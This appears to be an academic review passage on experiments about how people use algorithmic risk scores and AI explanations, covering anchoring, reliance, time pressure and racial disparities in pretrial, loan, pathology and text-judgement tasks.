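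Feedback failed because many participants, after learning whether a borrower had defaulted, began treating their own predictions as yes-or-no guesses. After the first case, answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common in the pretrial task and 2.8 times as common in the loan task. The Brier score penalizes such overconfident answers. In the pretrial task, the share of answers that matched the model's also fell, from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% afterwards.

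All of these scores look less impressive when compared with giving the same answer every time. In the pretrial sample, 32.3% of defendants broke the terms of their release, and in the loan sample 26% of borrowers defaulted. Answering 30% every time, without reading any profiles, would have averaged about 0.781 on defendants and 0.806 on loans. That beats the participants who saw only the risk score in both tasks, and Update does only slightly better. The unaided pretrial participants did no better than someone who always answers 50%, which guarantees a score of 0.75.

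The score may therefore have helped people mainly by showing them the general level of risk, and less by helping them tell one case from another. The first answers in Update also suggest this. Participants gave them before seeing the model's prediction for that case, as in Baseline, yet the answers averaged 0.772 on defendants and 0.799 on loans. They already showed around 70% of Update's advantage over working alone. Green and Chen conclude that people had learned from the predictions for earlier cases, and in the loan task the first answers improved sharply after a single case.

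This makes the result for explanations harder to interpret. Even the model beat the lazy strategy by only about 0.02, so an explanation that helped people distinguish between cases had little room to raise their scores. A large benefit would probably have been detected, since Update's advantage of 0.008 over the bare score in the pretrial task was statistically significant. But the averages might have looked much the same whether participants understood the explanations well, misread them or skipped them.

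### Did people know when to rely on the score?

For the second principle, Green and Chen needed a measure of how far the score moved each prediction:

*I* = (*p* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

Here *p* is the participant's prediction, *r* is the model's, and *b* is the average prediction of Baseline participants for the same case. Suppose people without the score put an applicant's risk at 20% on average, the model predicts 40%, and a participant who has seen the score answers 30%. The influence is (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5, because her answer is halfway between the Baseline average and the model's prediction. An influence of 0 means she ignored the model, and 1 means she adopted its number. Green and Chen left out cases where *r* and *b* differed by less than 5 points, because dividing by such a small number gives unstable results.

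Except in Update, where *b* is the participant's own first answer, the measure relies on other people's guesses. A participant who would have said 30% anyway also gets an influence of 0.5, even though the score didn't affect her answer. These errors should average out over thousands of predictions, but the influence for a single answer means little. A high influence, like high agreement, isn't good or bad in itself.

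If people calibrated their reliance, the model would influence them more in cases where it was more accurate. Across five conditions in each of two tasks, this happened only once in ten tests, with explanations in the loan task. In the pretrial task, people with explanations relied on the model less when it was more accurate. The same thing happened with the bare score and with Feedback, so it should not be attributed to the explanations. The loan result is uncertain because its p-value of 0.006, though strong for a single test, narrowly fails the strictest usual correction for ten tests.

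The standard was also hard to meet. If the model gives two borrowers a 30% risk, and one repays while the other defaults, it scores 0.91 on the first and 0.51 on the second. A participant could rely on it more in the first case only if she knew something about the borrower that the model had missed, but in the loan task she saw the same seven inputs as the model. She could do a little better by following the model more closely when it predicts very low risks, because a well-calibrated prediction of 10% scores 0.91 on average and one of 50% scores 0.75. So reliance that tracks quality might only reflect a habit of believing low risk predictions.

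Participants also rated the algorithm's accuracy and their confidence in their own decisions. Higher ratings did not go with better performance in any condition, and in several they went with worse performance. Most participants probably couldn't have rated the algorithm well, though, because only those in the Feedback condition learned how cases had turned out. Those in Feedback did no better, which suggests that 40 outcomes are too few to learn from, or that people don't keep track of them.

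Judges and loan officers don't usually get immediate feedback either, so the problem is not limited to the experiment. Green and Chen (2020) warn in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions bring in algorithms to improve human decisions and then ask the same humans to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

### The same score, but more influence against Black defendants

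The loan data did not include race, so Green and Chen could test their third principle only on defendants. When the model predicted a higher risk than unaided people did, the bare score had an influence of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. If unaided people predicted a 30% risk and the model predicted 40%, participants who saw the score would on average predict 35% for a Black defendant and about 31% for a white one.

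The gap ran in the same direction in all five conditions with a score, though it wasn't statistically significant in Default or Explanation. It was smallest in Update, at 0.07, but that figure isn't quite comparable with the others because the starting point in Update was the participant's own first answer, which earlier scores had already shaped. A second measure, which doesn't depend on a starting point, also showed a smaller gap in Update than with the bare score. The average difference between the participants' answers and the model's was 2.3 points higher for Black defendants than for white ones with the bare score, and 0.6 points higher in Update.

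An earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), suggests where some of this comes from. Each of 554 Mechanical Turk workers predicted the risk of 25 defendants, and 304 of the workers saw a bare score while 250 saw none. The score again helped, raising average performance from 0.756 to 0.786, and people again did worse than the model, which reached 0.807. When the model predicted a higher risk than people did, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it predicted a lower risk, race made no difference. The gap is much smaller than the later one of 0.38, perhaps partly because Green and Chen averaged the predictions about each defendant before calculating the influence.

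Participants in this experiment went above the model's prediction 30% of the time for Black defendants and 22% of the time for white ones. They tended to do so when the defendant was young, faced a violent charge or had prior arrests, convictions or failures to appear. Once Green and Chen accounted for these features, race had no significant effect on how far people departed from the model. But the model had already used all of these features, and Black defendants in the data had longer criminal records on average, so counting a record twice hurt them more. Double counting is only part of the explanation, because race directly affected how strongly people followed the model toward higher risk estimates.

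Green and Chen designed the explanations in the later experiment partly to prevent double counting. The explanations don't seem to have prevented it, or at least not enough of it, because participants who saw them still departed from the model in a way that favoured white defendants.

### Five strategies, in the participants' own words

In the exit survey, Green and Chen asked people how they had made their predictions. The answers describe five ways of using the score:

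- follow it in most or all cases;
- start from it and adjust for the profile;
- make a prediction first, then adjust it toward the score;
- rely on the score only when unsure;
- ignore it.

Green and Chen don't report how many people used each. They do for the earlier experiment, where 156 of the 304 participants with a score described a strategy, and nobody's answer went under "only when unsure":

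| Strategy | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the model's prediction and adjust | 79 | 0.79 |
| Decide first, then take the prediction into account | 58 | 0.79 |
| Follow the prediction completely | 10 | 0.81 |
| Ignore the prediction | 9 | 0.77 |

These are some of the earliest descriptions of the shortcuts people take with a risk score. Following the score completely takes the least effort and also worked best, although ten people are too few to prove much. Starting from the score and adjusting can lead to anchoring, and one participant wrote of using the scores "as an anchor point". But since most participants did worse than the model, many would have done better by adjusting less.

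Relying on the score only when unsure seems sensible if people know when they should be unsure. Participants who were more confident overall did not do better, which suggests that people may not know this. They could still have been right about which of their own cases were hard, but the survey measured only general confidence.

The two most common strategies also inspired two of the later conditions. Default makes people start from the model's number, and Update makes them decide first. Green and Chen assigned these conditions at random, so the results from them are better evidence than the survey. In the survey, people who said they had used one strategy did as well as those who said they had used the other. But participants assigned to decide first did better than those given only the score. That may be because the strategy itself is better, or because answering twice makes people spend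 more time on each case and learn more from the score.

The survey answers are weaker evidence about what people were thinking. Participants wrote them after the last case, about half of those in the earlier experiment didn't describe a strategy, and someone who adjusted the score at first may have been copying it by the end. The self-reports had some accuracy, since participants in the earlier experiment who said the score had influenced them more had in fact moved further toward it. But it is easier for people to know how much they relied on a score than how they used it.

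The strategies also cover only how people used the score, not how they interpreted the explanation. "Start from it and adjust" describes what someone did with the number 40%, but not whether she read the list of features below it, which features she noticed, or whether she took "interest rate" to mean that high rates cause defaults. The published strategies aren't broken down by condition either, so it's unclear from them whether people with an explanation used the score differently.

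### Lower estimates, but no more loans

A loan officer has to estimate risk and decide how much of it is acceptable. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a risk score, without an explanation, changes how much risk people accept. Some of the 2,140 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, decided whether to release defendants. Others decided whether to approve government home-improvement loans meant to help people on low incomes.

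People who reject more applicants when shown the score might be giving risk more weight, or they might simply think the applicants are riskier. Asking them to estimate the risk would make them think about it and so affect their decisions. Green and Chen therefore had three quarters of the participants make decisions and the rest estimate risks. They used the average estimate for each case as the risk that the deciders perceived, with separate averages for participants who saw a score and those who didn't.

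In the loan task, seeing the score lowered the average risk estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%, but the rejection rate barely changed, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more cautious. In their model, an applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it. Using a simulation, they estimate that better risk estimates alone would have reduced rejections to 14.9%, but the added caution raised them to 23.2%.

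In the pretrial task, by contrast, people became more sensitive to differences in risk when they saw the score. They were less likely to detain a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and more likely to detain one with a perceived risk of 60%. In a simulation, this change widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Green and Chen don't know why the two tasks differed.

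The loan result may also be due to the deciders paying less attention to the score, since the estimators earned a bonus for accuracy and the deciders did not. If the deciders still believed that applicants were nearly as risky as before, they would have rejected nearly as many without becoming any more cautious. They can't have ignored the score completely, because a larger fall in an applicant's estimated risk tended to go with a lower rejection rate. This reading also explains the pretrial result less well.

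Participants who had seen a risk score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't, but their decisions appeared to give risk more weight. If Green and Chen are right about this change, people would not report it in an exit survey.

### Online workers and professionals

None of the participants was accountable for a decision, and hardly any money depended on their answers. An average unaided participant in the 2019 pretrial task earned a bonus of about $1.50 and could have earned about $1.61 by copying the model every time, so participants had little financial reason to study an explanation.

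Judges also know more about the task and may trust scores less. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges believed a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. Judges see defendants' faces and hear their names, which could lead to more racial bias than a one-word description of race does.

Green and Chen defend the use of lay participants by noting that judges show many of the same cognitive biases as other people, and that financial professionals are even more prone to some of them. They recommend lay experiments as a cheap way to find problems before anyone uses an algorithm on real defendants, not as a replacement for studying professionals. That seems right, although such experiments could miss problems that only professionals have. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds evidence that a lenient recommendation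 makes judges more lenient because it protects them from blame if things go wrong, an incentive that online workers don't have.

Experiments with lay participants also sometimes disagree. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021), online participants judged most cases in under ten seconds and did not anchor on the score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) disputes the finding about anchoring. It compares the same participants with an ideal decision-maker and concludes that their reliance was closer to the right level in the condition without anchoring. Whichever analysis is right, the speed is a problem, because ten seconds is barely enough to read a profile and a number, let alone an explanation.

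The racial disparities may not carry over to every setting. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but also a shortage of good studies. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, giving staff a risk score reduced racial disparities in harm among children with low scores. This does not directly contradict Green and Chen, because the experiment measured harm to children, while they measured the score's influence on people's predictions. It does show that biased responses to a score need not make the final result less fair.

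Professionals may also use shortcuts that online workers didn't mention. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. This is similar to relying on the score only when unsure, but it depends on how extreme the score is rather than how sure the caseworker feels. This shortcut could work well if mid-range scores carry little information, but it would also lead caseworkers to overlook a mid-range score for a family they had wrongly thought safe.

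## A model of anchoring on AI predictions and two tests of it

Green and Chen measured how far a risk score moved people's answers, but people may change their answers because they trust the score, doubt themselves or stop thinking early. Rastogi and colleagues proposed a formula in which a person reaches an answer by combining the facts of the case, the AI's output and their own prior opinion. In this formula, a bias is too much or too little weight on one of the three. They then ran two experiments to test whether more time makes people depend less on an AI's prediction.

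### A weight for each influence

Suppose a teacher has to predict whether a student will pass or fail a class. Under Bayes' rule, an ideal reasoner combines evidence by multiplying odds. If the teacher starts with no opinion, his odds are 1 to 1. If the student's record is three times as typical of students who fail as of students who pass, the odds become 3 to 1 in favour of "fail". An AI prediction is one more piece of evidence, so it adds one more factor:

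odds of "pass" = *d* × *a* × *p*

Here *d* is how many times more likely such data are for a student who passes than for one who fails, *a* is the same ratio for the AI's output, and *p* is the prior odds of passing. The teacher predicts "pass" if the result is above 1.

To allow for biases, Rastogi and colleagues raise each factor to a power:

odds of "pass" = *d*ᵅ × *a*ᵝ × *p*ᵞ

When all three exponents are 1, the model matches the ideal reasoner. An exponent above 1 gives its factor too much weight, one between 0 and 1 gives it too little, and a negative one turns evidence for an answer into evidence against it.

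Take a case where the data favour "fail" by 3 to 1, the AI's output favours "pass" by 2 to 1, and the teacher has no prior opinion. If β is 1, the odds of passing are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and he predicts "fail". If β is 2, the AI's factor becomes 4, the odds are 4/3, and he predicts "pass". The answer changes at a β of about 1.6. This is how the formula expresses anchoring, and it can express three other biases in a similar way:

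| Bias | Exponent changed | *d* | *a* | *p* | Odds of "pass" without bias | With bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the AI | β = 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 (fail) | 1.33 (pass) |
| Confirmation bias | γ = 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 4/3 | 0.89 (fail) | 1.19 (pass) |
| Selective accessibility | α = −0.63 | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 (fail) | 4 (pass) |
| Weak evidence effect | β = −2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 (pass) | 0.69 (fail) |

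Selective accessibility means using only the data that support one side. Suppose the data favour "fail" by 3 to 1 overall, because past failures favour "fail" by 6 to 1 and long study hours favour "pass" by 2 to 1. A teacher who notices only the study hours treats the data as 2 to 1 for "pass", which corresponds to an exponent α of about −0.63. The weak evidence effect is a tendency to treat weak evidence for one answer as a reason to choose the opposite answer. Rastogi and colleagues describe such reversals with exponents below −1, but any negative exponent reverses the evidence.

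The exponents are hard to recover from people's choices. Doubling all three squares the odds, which leaves them on the same side of 1, so a β of 2 changes decisions only if the other two weights don't also double. Researchers could also attribute the same behaviour to a different exponent. *Weighting Bayesian information in human judgment under uncertainty* likewise explains biases as uneven weights in Bayes' rule, but it attributes anchoring to excess weight on the prior. This makes sense if the teacher sees the AI's answer first and takes it as his starting opinion.

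Even a β of 1 isn't always ideal. Multiplying *d* and *a* as separate factors assumes that the teacher perceives the data and the AI's output independently, given the answer. If many absences make him pessimistic and also cause the AI to predict "fail", the formula counts the absences twice, even though the weights are unbiased. Green and Chen had hoped to prevent this double counting.

The formula also can't represent how a reader interprets an AI explanation, only how much weight they give it. Its AI factor combines the prediction and any explanation, so a teacher who copies the prediction could have the same β as one who ignores it but finds the bar chart persuasive.

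### Why people might stop adjusting too soon

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it stopped on. When people then estimated the number of countries, their answers were too close to the number on the wheel, even though it was irrelevant to the question. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* argues that such a bias can result from a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. On this "resource-rational" account, people adjust their estimate away from the anchor, here the number on the wheel, until the reduction in error is no longer worth the extra time and effort.

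A loan officer might see a model's prediction of 40% when careful thought would lead her to 24%. Suppose each adjustment halves the remaining distance, so her estimate moves to 32%, then 28%, then 26%. If the effort of each adjustment is as bad for her as 3 points of error, her error and effort add up to 16 points with no adjustment, 11 after one, 10 after two and 11 after three. She does best to stop after two, at 28%. If each adjustment takes half as much effort, she does best to stop after three, at 26%. In both cases her estimate stays too close to the model's, because adjusting further would take more effort than the added accuracy is worth to her.

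*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a game about buses. Participants saw a timetable and ten past departures, and predicted when a passenger's bus would leave. In the second of two experiments, they first had to say whether the bus would leave before or after a given time, which served as the anchor. Forty-three people completed this experiment and understood the rules correctly. They moved 44% of the way from the anchor to the right answer in rounds where they lost points only for errors, and 25% of the way in rounds where they lost points only for each second they took.

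So people do adjust less when taking time is heavily penalized, at least in a game with clear penalties. Lieder and colleagues conclude that anchoring might not be a cognitive bias when judged by how people ought to reason with limited time. They also note that people may take a supplied anchor as a hint that the right answer is nearby, which would often be a fair assumption for an AI prediction.

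### Ten seconds or twenty-five

If people stay close to an AI's prediction because adjusting takes time, more time should make them disagree with it more often when they have reason to. Rastogi and colleagues tested this on 47 Mechanical Turk workers, who predicted whether students would pass a class from ten facts about each one, such as absences, weekly study hours and the parents' education. The participants practised on 15 students and learned the correct answer after each. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in four blocks of nine and in random order, and could not move on before the time was up.

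Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by participants' agreement with the AI, because a higher β in the formula makes agreement more likely. But agreeing with a correct prediction doesn't indicate a bias, so the test needed wrong predictions that participants could recognise as wrong. The researchers took eight cases of medium difficulty that the AI had got right, reversed the predictions shown on the screen, and put two of these cases in each block. They didn't use more because participants might have stopped trusting the AI.

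Participants disagreed with 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and with 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. Each extra second raised disagreement on the reversed cases by an estimated 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 1.8, so 15 more seconds could raise it by anywhere from 1.5 to 27 points. The interval is wide because each time limit had only two reversed cases per person, or 94 answers in all.

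A bigger problem is that everyone in this experiment saw the AI's prediction. With two possible answers, anyone who disagrees with a reversed prediction is right, and people will presumably be right more often when they have longer to read ten facts about a student, even without an AI. In the worked case, a participant with 10 seconds might read only part of the record and find that it favours "fail" by 1.5 to 1. The AI favours "pass" by 2 to 1, which outweighs that, so she answers "pass". With 25 seconds she finds the full 3 to 1 and answers "fail". Her β was 1 both times, so her answer changed only because she knew more about the student.

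Adjusting away from an anchor consists partly of taking in more information, so her first answer could still be called anchored, but only in the sense that she had too little time to read the file. To show that the AI's prediction was keeping people's answers close to it, the experiment needed a second group with the same time limits and no prediction.

### A rule for dividing up the time

More time for every case is expensive. Rastogi and colleagues give the example of a company whose software checks tens of thousands of invoices a day and passes the suspicious ones to a small team. Extra time can also do harm, if people use it to talk themselves out of a correct prediction. The share of cases that a person and an AI get right together is

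accuracy = *r* × *q* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *q*)

where *q* is the probability that the AI is right, *r* is how often the person agrees with it when it is right, and *w* is how often she agrees when it is wrong. (The paper's next equation, which adds time, lacks the "1 −" before *w*, apparently by a slip.)

Suppose an officer agrees with 95% of the AI's correct predictions and 80% of its wrong ones when she has 10 seconds per case, and with 85% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones when she has 25 seconds. The extra time lowers her accuracy from 87.5% to 81.5% if the AI is right 90% of the time, but raises it from about 61% to 69% if the AI is right 55% of the time. With these invented numbers, extra time improves accuracy only if the AI is right in fewer than 75% of cases.

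Nobody knows *q* for a particular case, so the rule uses the AI's own confidence, the probability it assigns to its prediction. Cases below 75% count as low confidence and the rest as high. Rastogi and colleagues assume that more time never lowers joint accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones, so the officer should spend the minimum on each high-confidence case and divide the remaining time among the others. If half the cases are of each kind and she has 17.5 seconds per case on average, she could spend 10 seconds on each high-confidence case and 25 on each low-confidence one.

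The proof is short because the assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. The argument for the assumption is that a person with no time can only copy the AI, and that with more time her accuracy moves toward what she could achieve alone. More time therefore raises her accuracy on cases where she is better than the AI and lowers it where she is worse. So the rule works only if the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy and people do better than the AI on cases where its confidence is low. It also assumes that the time limit on one case doesn't affect what the officer thinks of the AI on the next.

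### Testing the rule

The paper reports 479 participants in the second experiment, but the group sizes it lists add up to 480. The task was the same, except that the AI used only seven facts about each student while participants saw ten, so participants could know something the AI didn't. The experiment also added a group that worked without the AI. Each participant judged 40 students, half of them low-confidence cases for the AI.

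| Group | Seconds per case | Right, all cases | Right when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, time by confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, time by confidence, with label | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI alone got 60% of cases right. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the best assisted group was only as accurate as the people who worked alone. Correct predictions raised people's accuracy and wrong ones lowered it by about as much, so the predictions changed which cases people got right more than how many.

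The last column is much better evidence of the AI's influence than anything in the first experiment. On low-confidence cases, people without an AI and people in the "time by confidence" group both had 25 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people without it got 61.8% right, while the "time by confidence" group got 37.5% right. Reading time can't explain that difference, so the wrong predictions led many people to answers they would not have given on their own.

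Extra time did almost nothing to prevent this. People in the "time by confidence" group had 7.5 seconds more for these cases than people in the "constant time" group and did about 1 point better, compared with the 7 or 8 points expected from the rate estimated in the first experiment. The comparison is rough because the two sets of cases differed, but it gives little support for the idea that more time helps.

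The group that saw the AI's confidence labeled "low" or "high" in each case got 43.8% right when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. That is a statistically significant improvement over the other assisted groups, but still 18 points below people with no AI. The improvement also affects few cases. The AI was right in 24 of the 40 cases overall and 14 of the 20 high-confidence ones, so it was right in 10 of the 20 low-confidence ones, which is no better than chance. A gain of about 7 points on the 10 low-confidence cases it got wrong adds less than 2 points to overall accuracy.

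With only 10 seconds for high-confidence cases, people in the "time by confidence" group should have followed the AI closely. But they agreed with it in 84% of those cases, compared with 88% in the groups with constant or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people came to distrust the AI because they had time to study its predictions only when its confidence was low. If so, the time limit on some cases affected how people judged the AI on others. The researchers recommend that future models account for what people learn about an AI as they use it.

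Rastogi and colleagues call the label an "explanation", meaning a reason for the time limit. A label such as "low" indicates how far to trust a prediction but not which facts led to it, so the result isn't evidence of how people read a feature attribution or a counterfactual. No group got the label with a constant time limit, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate its effect from that of time. Extra time had little effect without the label, so the label probably accounts for most of the combined effect, although people may have needed the 25 seconds to act on it.

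### An adviser said to be right 85% of the time

Rastogi and colleagues told participants in both experiments that the AI was 85% accurate, and in the first they chose practice cases on which it had that accuracy. In the main part of the first experiment, counting the reversed predictions, 58% of the predictions shown were correct. In the second experiment, 60% were. The researchers used the high figure to induce anchoring, but it also gave participants a good reason to agree with the AI.

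A prediction from an AI that is right 85% of the time is evidence worth about 5.7 to 1 (85 / 15). In the case where the data favour "fail" by 3 to 1 and the AI predicts "pass", the odds of "pass" are 5.7 / 3 = 1.9, so an ideal reasoner with a β of 1 follows the AI. Such a reasoner should overrule the AI only when the data alone would make her more than 85% sure that it is wrong. People who worked without the AI in the second experiment were right 62% of the time, so most participants can't have had grounds for that much certainty very often.

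At its real accuracy of 60%, the AI's prediction is worth only 1.5 to 1. Someone who knew this but had a β of about 4.3 would treat it as worth 5.7 to 1 and make the same choices as an unbiased person who believed what the researchers told her. Agreement rates can't distinguish these two people, so they measure anchoring only if the researcher already knows how much trust would be reasonable. Rastogi and colleagues' experiments induce anchoring by creating misplaced trust, although they hold that the two have different mechanisms and need different remedies.

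The effect of the label also fits both readings. A participant who sees "low" may try to move away from the anchor, or she may conclude that the 85% doesn't apply to this student.

Trust in the stated accuracy is probably not the full explanation. In the first experiment, people overruled about half of the reversed predictions even with 10 seconds, which is more than a stated accuracy of 85% would seem to justify. They may have found those students easy to judge, or noticed that the AI was making more mistakes than it had during practice. Overruling the AI this often doesn't show that they were free of anchoring, because people can discount an adviser's opinions in general and still give them too much weight in particular cases.

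A better test would vary what participants believe about the AI. One group could see predictions that they know a computer picked at random, like the numbers on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. A reasonable person would ignore them, so any pull toward them would be anchoring in the strict sense. The remedy depends on why people follow wrong predictions. If someone has exaggerated the AI's accuracy, the remedy is to give people an honest figure. If they know the figure and still stay too close to the prediction, longer time limits make more sense.

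### Later experiments on time pressure

Later studies tested time pressure with experts and with chatbots. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. The experts judged 20 images alone and, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate. For half of the images in each round, they had only 10 seconds.

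Because this design records everyone's own first answer, the experimenters could calculate the "weight of advice", the same fraction Green and Chen used to measure influence in their Update condition. An expert who moves halfway from her first answer to the AI's gives the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the answers, the AI's weight was 0.41 without a time limit and 0.48 with one, while the weight of the experts' own first answers fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

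Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as moderate anchoring that gets stronger under time pressure. But they also note that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality cancels out part of the error in each. The increase under time pressure may also be rational, because the experts had reason to trust themselves less when rushed. Working alone, they missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points without a time limit and 15.3 with one. With the AI, the average error was about 12 points in both conditions.

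They also counted clearer failures, in which a wrong AI estimate moved an expert from the correct side of a clinically important 25% threshold to the other side. This happened in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), 19 with the time limit and 19 without. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure, at 28 points instead of 19, but the number of cases was small. In another 29 judgements, a correct AI estimate moved the expert to the correct side of the threshold.

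With every AI estimate, the experts also saw explanations, which were example images and a display of the cells the AI had detected. The experiment therefore can't show whether the explanations strengthened or weakened the experts' anchoring on the AI's number.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is often wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and give confident wrong answers to others. In one experiment with 485 people, some had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

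Some of the agreement with the chatbot's wrong answers was probably coincidence. Those answers were the tempting ones, and participants with no time limit were right only 47% of the time on a puzzle without the chatbot, so many would have made the same mistake by themselves. Participants also decided whether to open the chat, and those who did may have already chosen not to work the puzzle out, in which case more time would have helped them little.

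Motivation seems to have mattered more. In another experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people, one group earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had not just become suspicious of all its answers. Resource-rational anchoring predicts such an effect, because people who made errors missed out on payment. But the feedback also showed them that the chatbot was often wrong, so it's unclear how much payment and feedback each contributed.

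Experiments outside AI don't settle whether time and effort reduce anchoring either. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes earlier work in which people with depleted mental resources adjusted less from an anchor, but in its own test, grogginess from being woken at night did not make anchoring worse. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of consumers' price judgements in which time pressure had no significant effect on anchoring.

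Some of the disagreement may come from which answer people have in mind first. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in emergency medicine, compares Rastogi and colleagues with a study by Cao and colleagues in which people made an initial decision before they saw the AI's recommendation. Those with more time were more likely to switch from their own decision to the AI's. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* offers a model that would account for both results. In the model, a person revises a belief by drawing mental samples one at a time, and if she stops after a few, she stays close to her starting point. That can be a number someone has given her or her own previous answer. With more time, she would then move further from whichever came first, the AI's prediction or her own judgement.

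## What changes when an explanation is added

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment has to show some participants the AI's advice with the explanation and others the same advice without it. Green and Chen made this comparison and found no clear gain in accuracy. Other early experiments found that explanations made people more accurate, but in all eight studies reviewed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Those participants would have improved by agreeing with the AI more often for any reason, so a gain in accuracy is not evidence that they understood the explanation.

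### An adviser no better than the person

Bansal and colleagues therefore picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering reasoning questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions right. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that, according to LIME, most supported the AI's answer. No software of the time could write good explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers prepared short arguments for the answers, including the wrong ones.

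In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights explaining the answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing confidence in any of the three tasks. Explaining the AI's answer tended to help people when the answer was right, but in two of the tasks it made them more likely to accept wrong answers. In the third, which used book reviews, people who saw highlights did 5% better on the AI's errors than people who saw only its confidence.

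The overall averages may hide a lopsided effect. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews. If highlights had raised agreement by 5 percentage points on every review, a participant would have gained about 2.1 correct answers on those 42 and lost 0.4 on the other eight, a net improvement of more than 3 percentage points. But accuracy on beer reviews did not improve. Either the highlights barely affected people, or they raised agreement with wrong advice several times more than agreement with right advice. The second is quite possible, because people already accepted most of the right advice and had little room to accept more.

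Participants' own descriptions suggest that, for the reviews, explanations influenced people by guiding what they read, rather than by making an answer seem right because it came with a reason. Of those who had seen explanations in any task, 42% mentioned using them, 9% said they used them to skim, and only 5% said they used them to check the AI's reasoning. Suppose a beer review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive and highlights the praise. A reader who skims the highlights never reaches the complaint. She agrees with the AI because the words she read were positive, and she would have made the same mistake if a friend had marked up the review. In Rastogi and colleagues' formula, the highlights changed the evidence she took from the case, but may not have changed the weight she gave the AI.

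Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the words supporting each answer in a different colour. In a pilot study, this did less harm when the AI was wrong. That could be because people were skimming, or because they were less impressed by an AI that showed evidence against its own answer. The result doesn't distinguish between the two.

Skimming can't account for the LSAT result, because the explanation gave participants more text to read. They may just have found the arguments convincing. Being persuaded by an argument isn't obviously a shortcut, particularly when the question is hard and the case for a wrong answer is decent. Language models can now produce arguments like this for almost any answer, which makes the LSAT condition more relevant than it was in 2020. However, a researcher wrote the arguments in the study, and the AI's answers came from a much weaker model than those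 now in use.

Early experience with the AI also seems to have mattered. Participants found out after each review whether they had been right. One who judged book reviews followed the AI at first and "stopped after I got 2 incorrect answers". Another, who judged beer reviews, began without relying on the AI, made several mistakes and then followed it every time. This could be anchoring on a first impression or ordinary learning from results. Everyone in a task saw the reviews in the same order, so the experiment can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers would have to show one group the AI's errors early and another group the same errors late, then check whether the groups still differed after seeing all the reviews.

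### Does the reason need any content?

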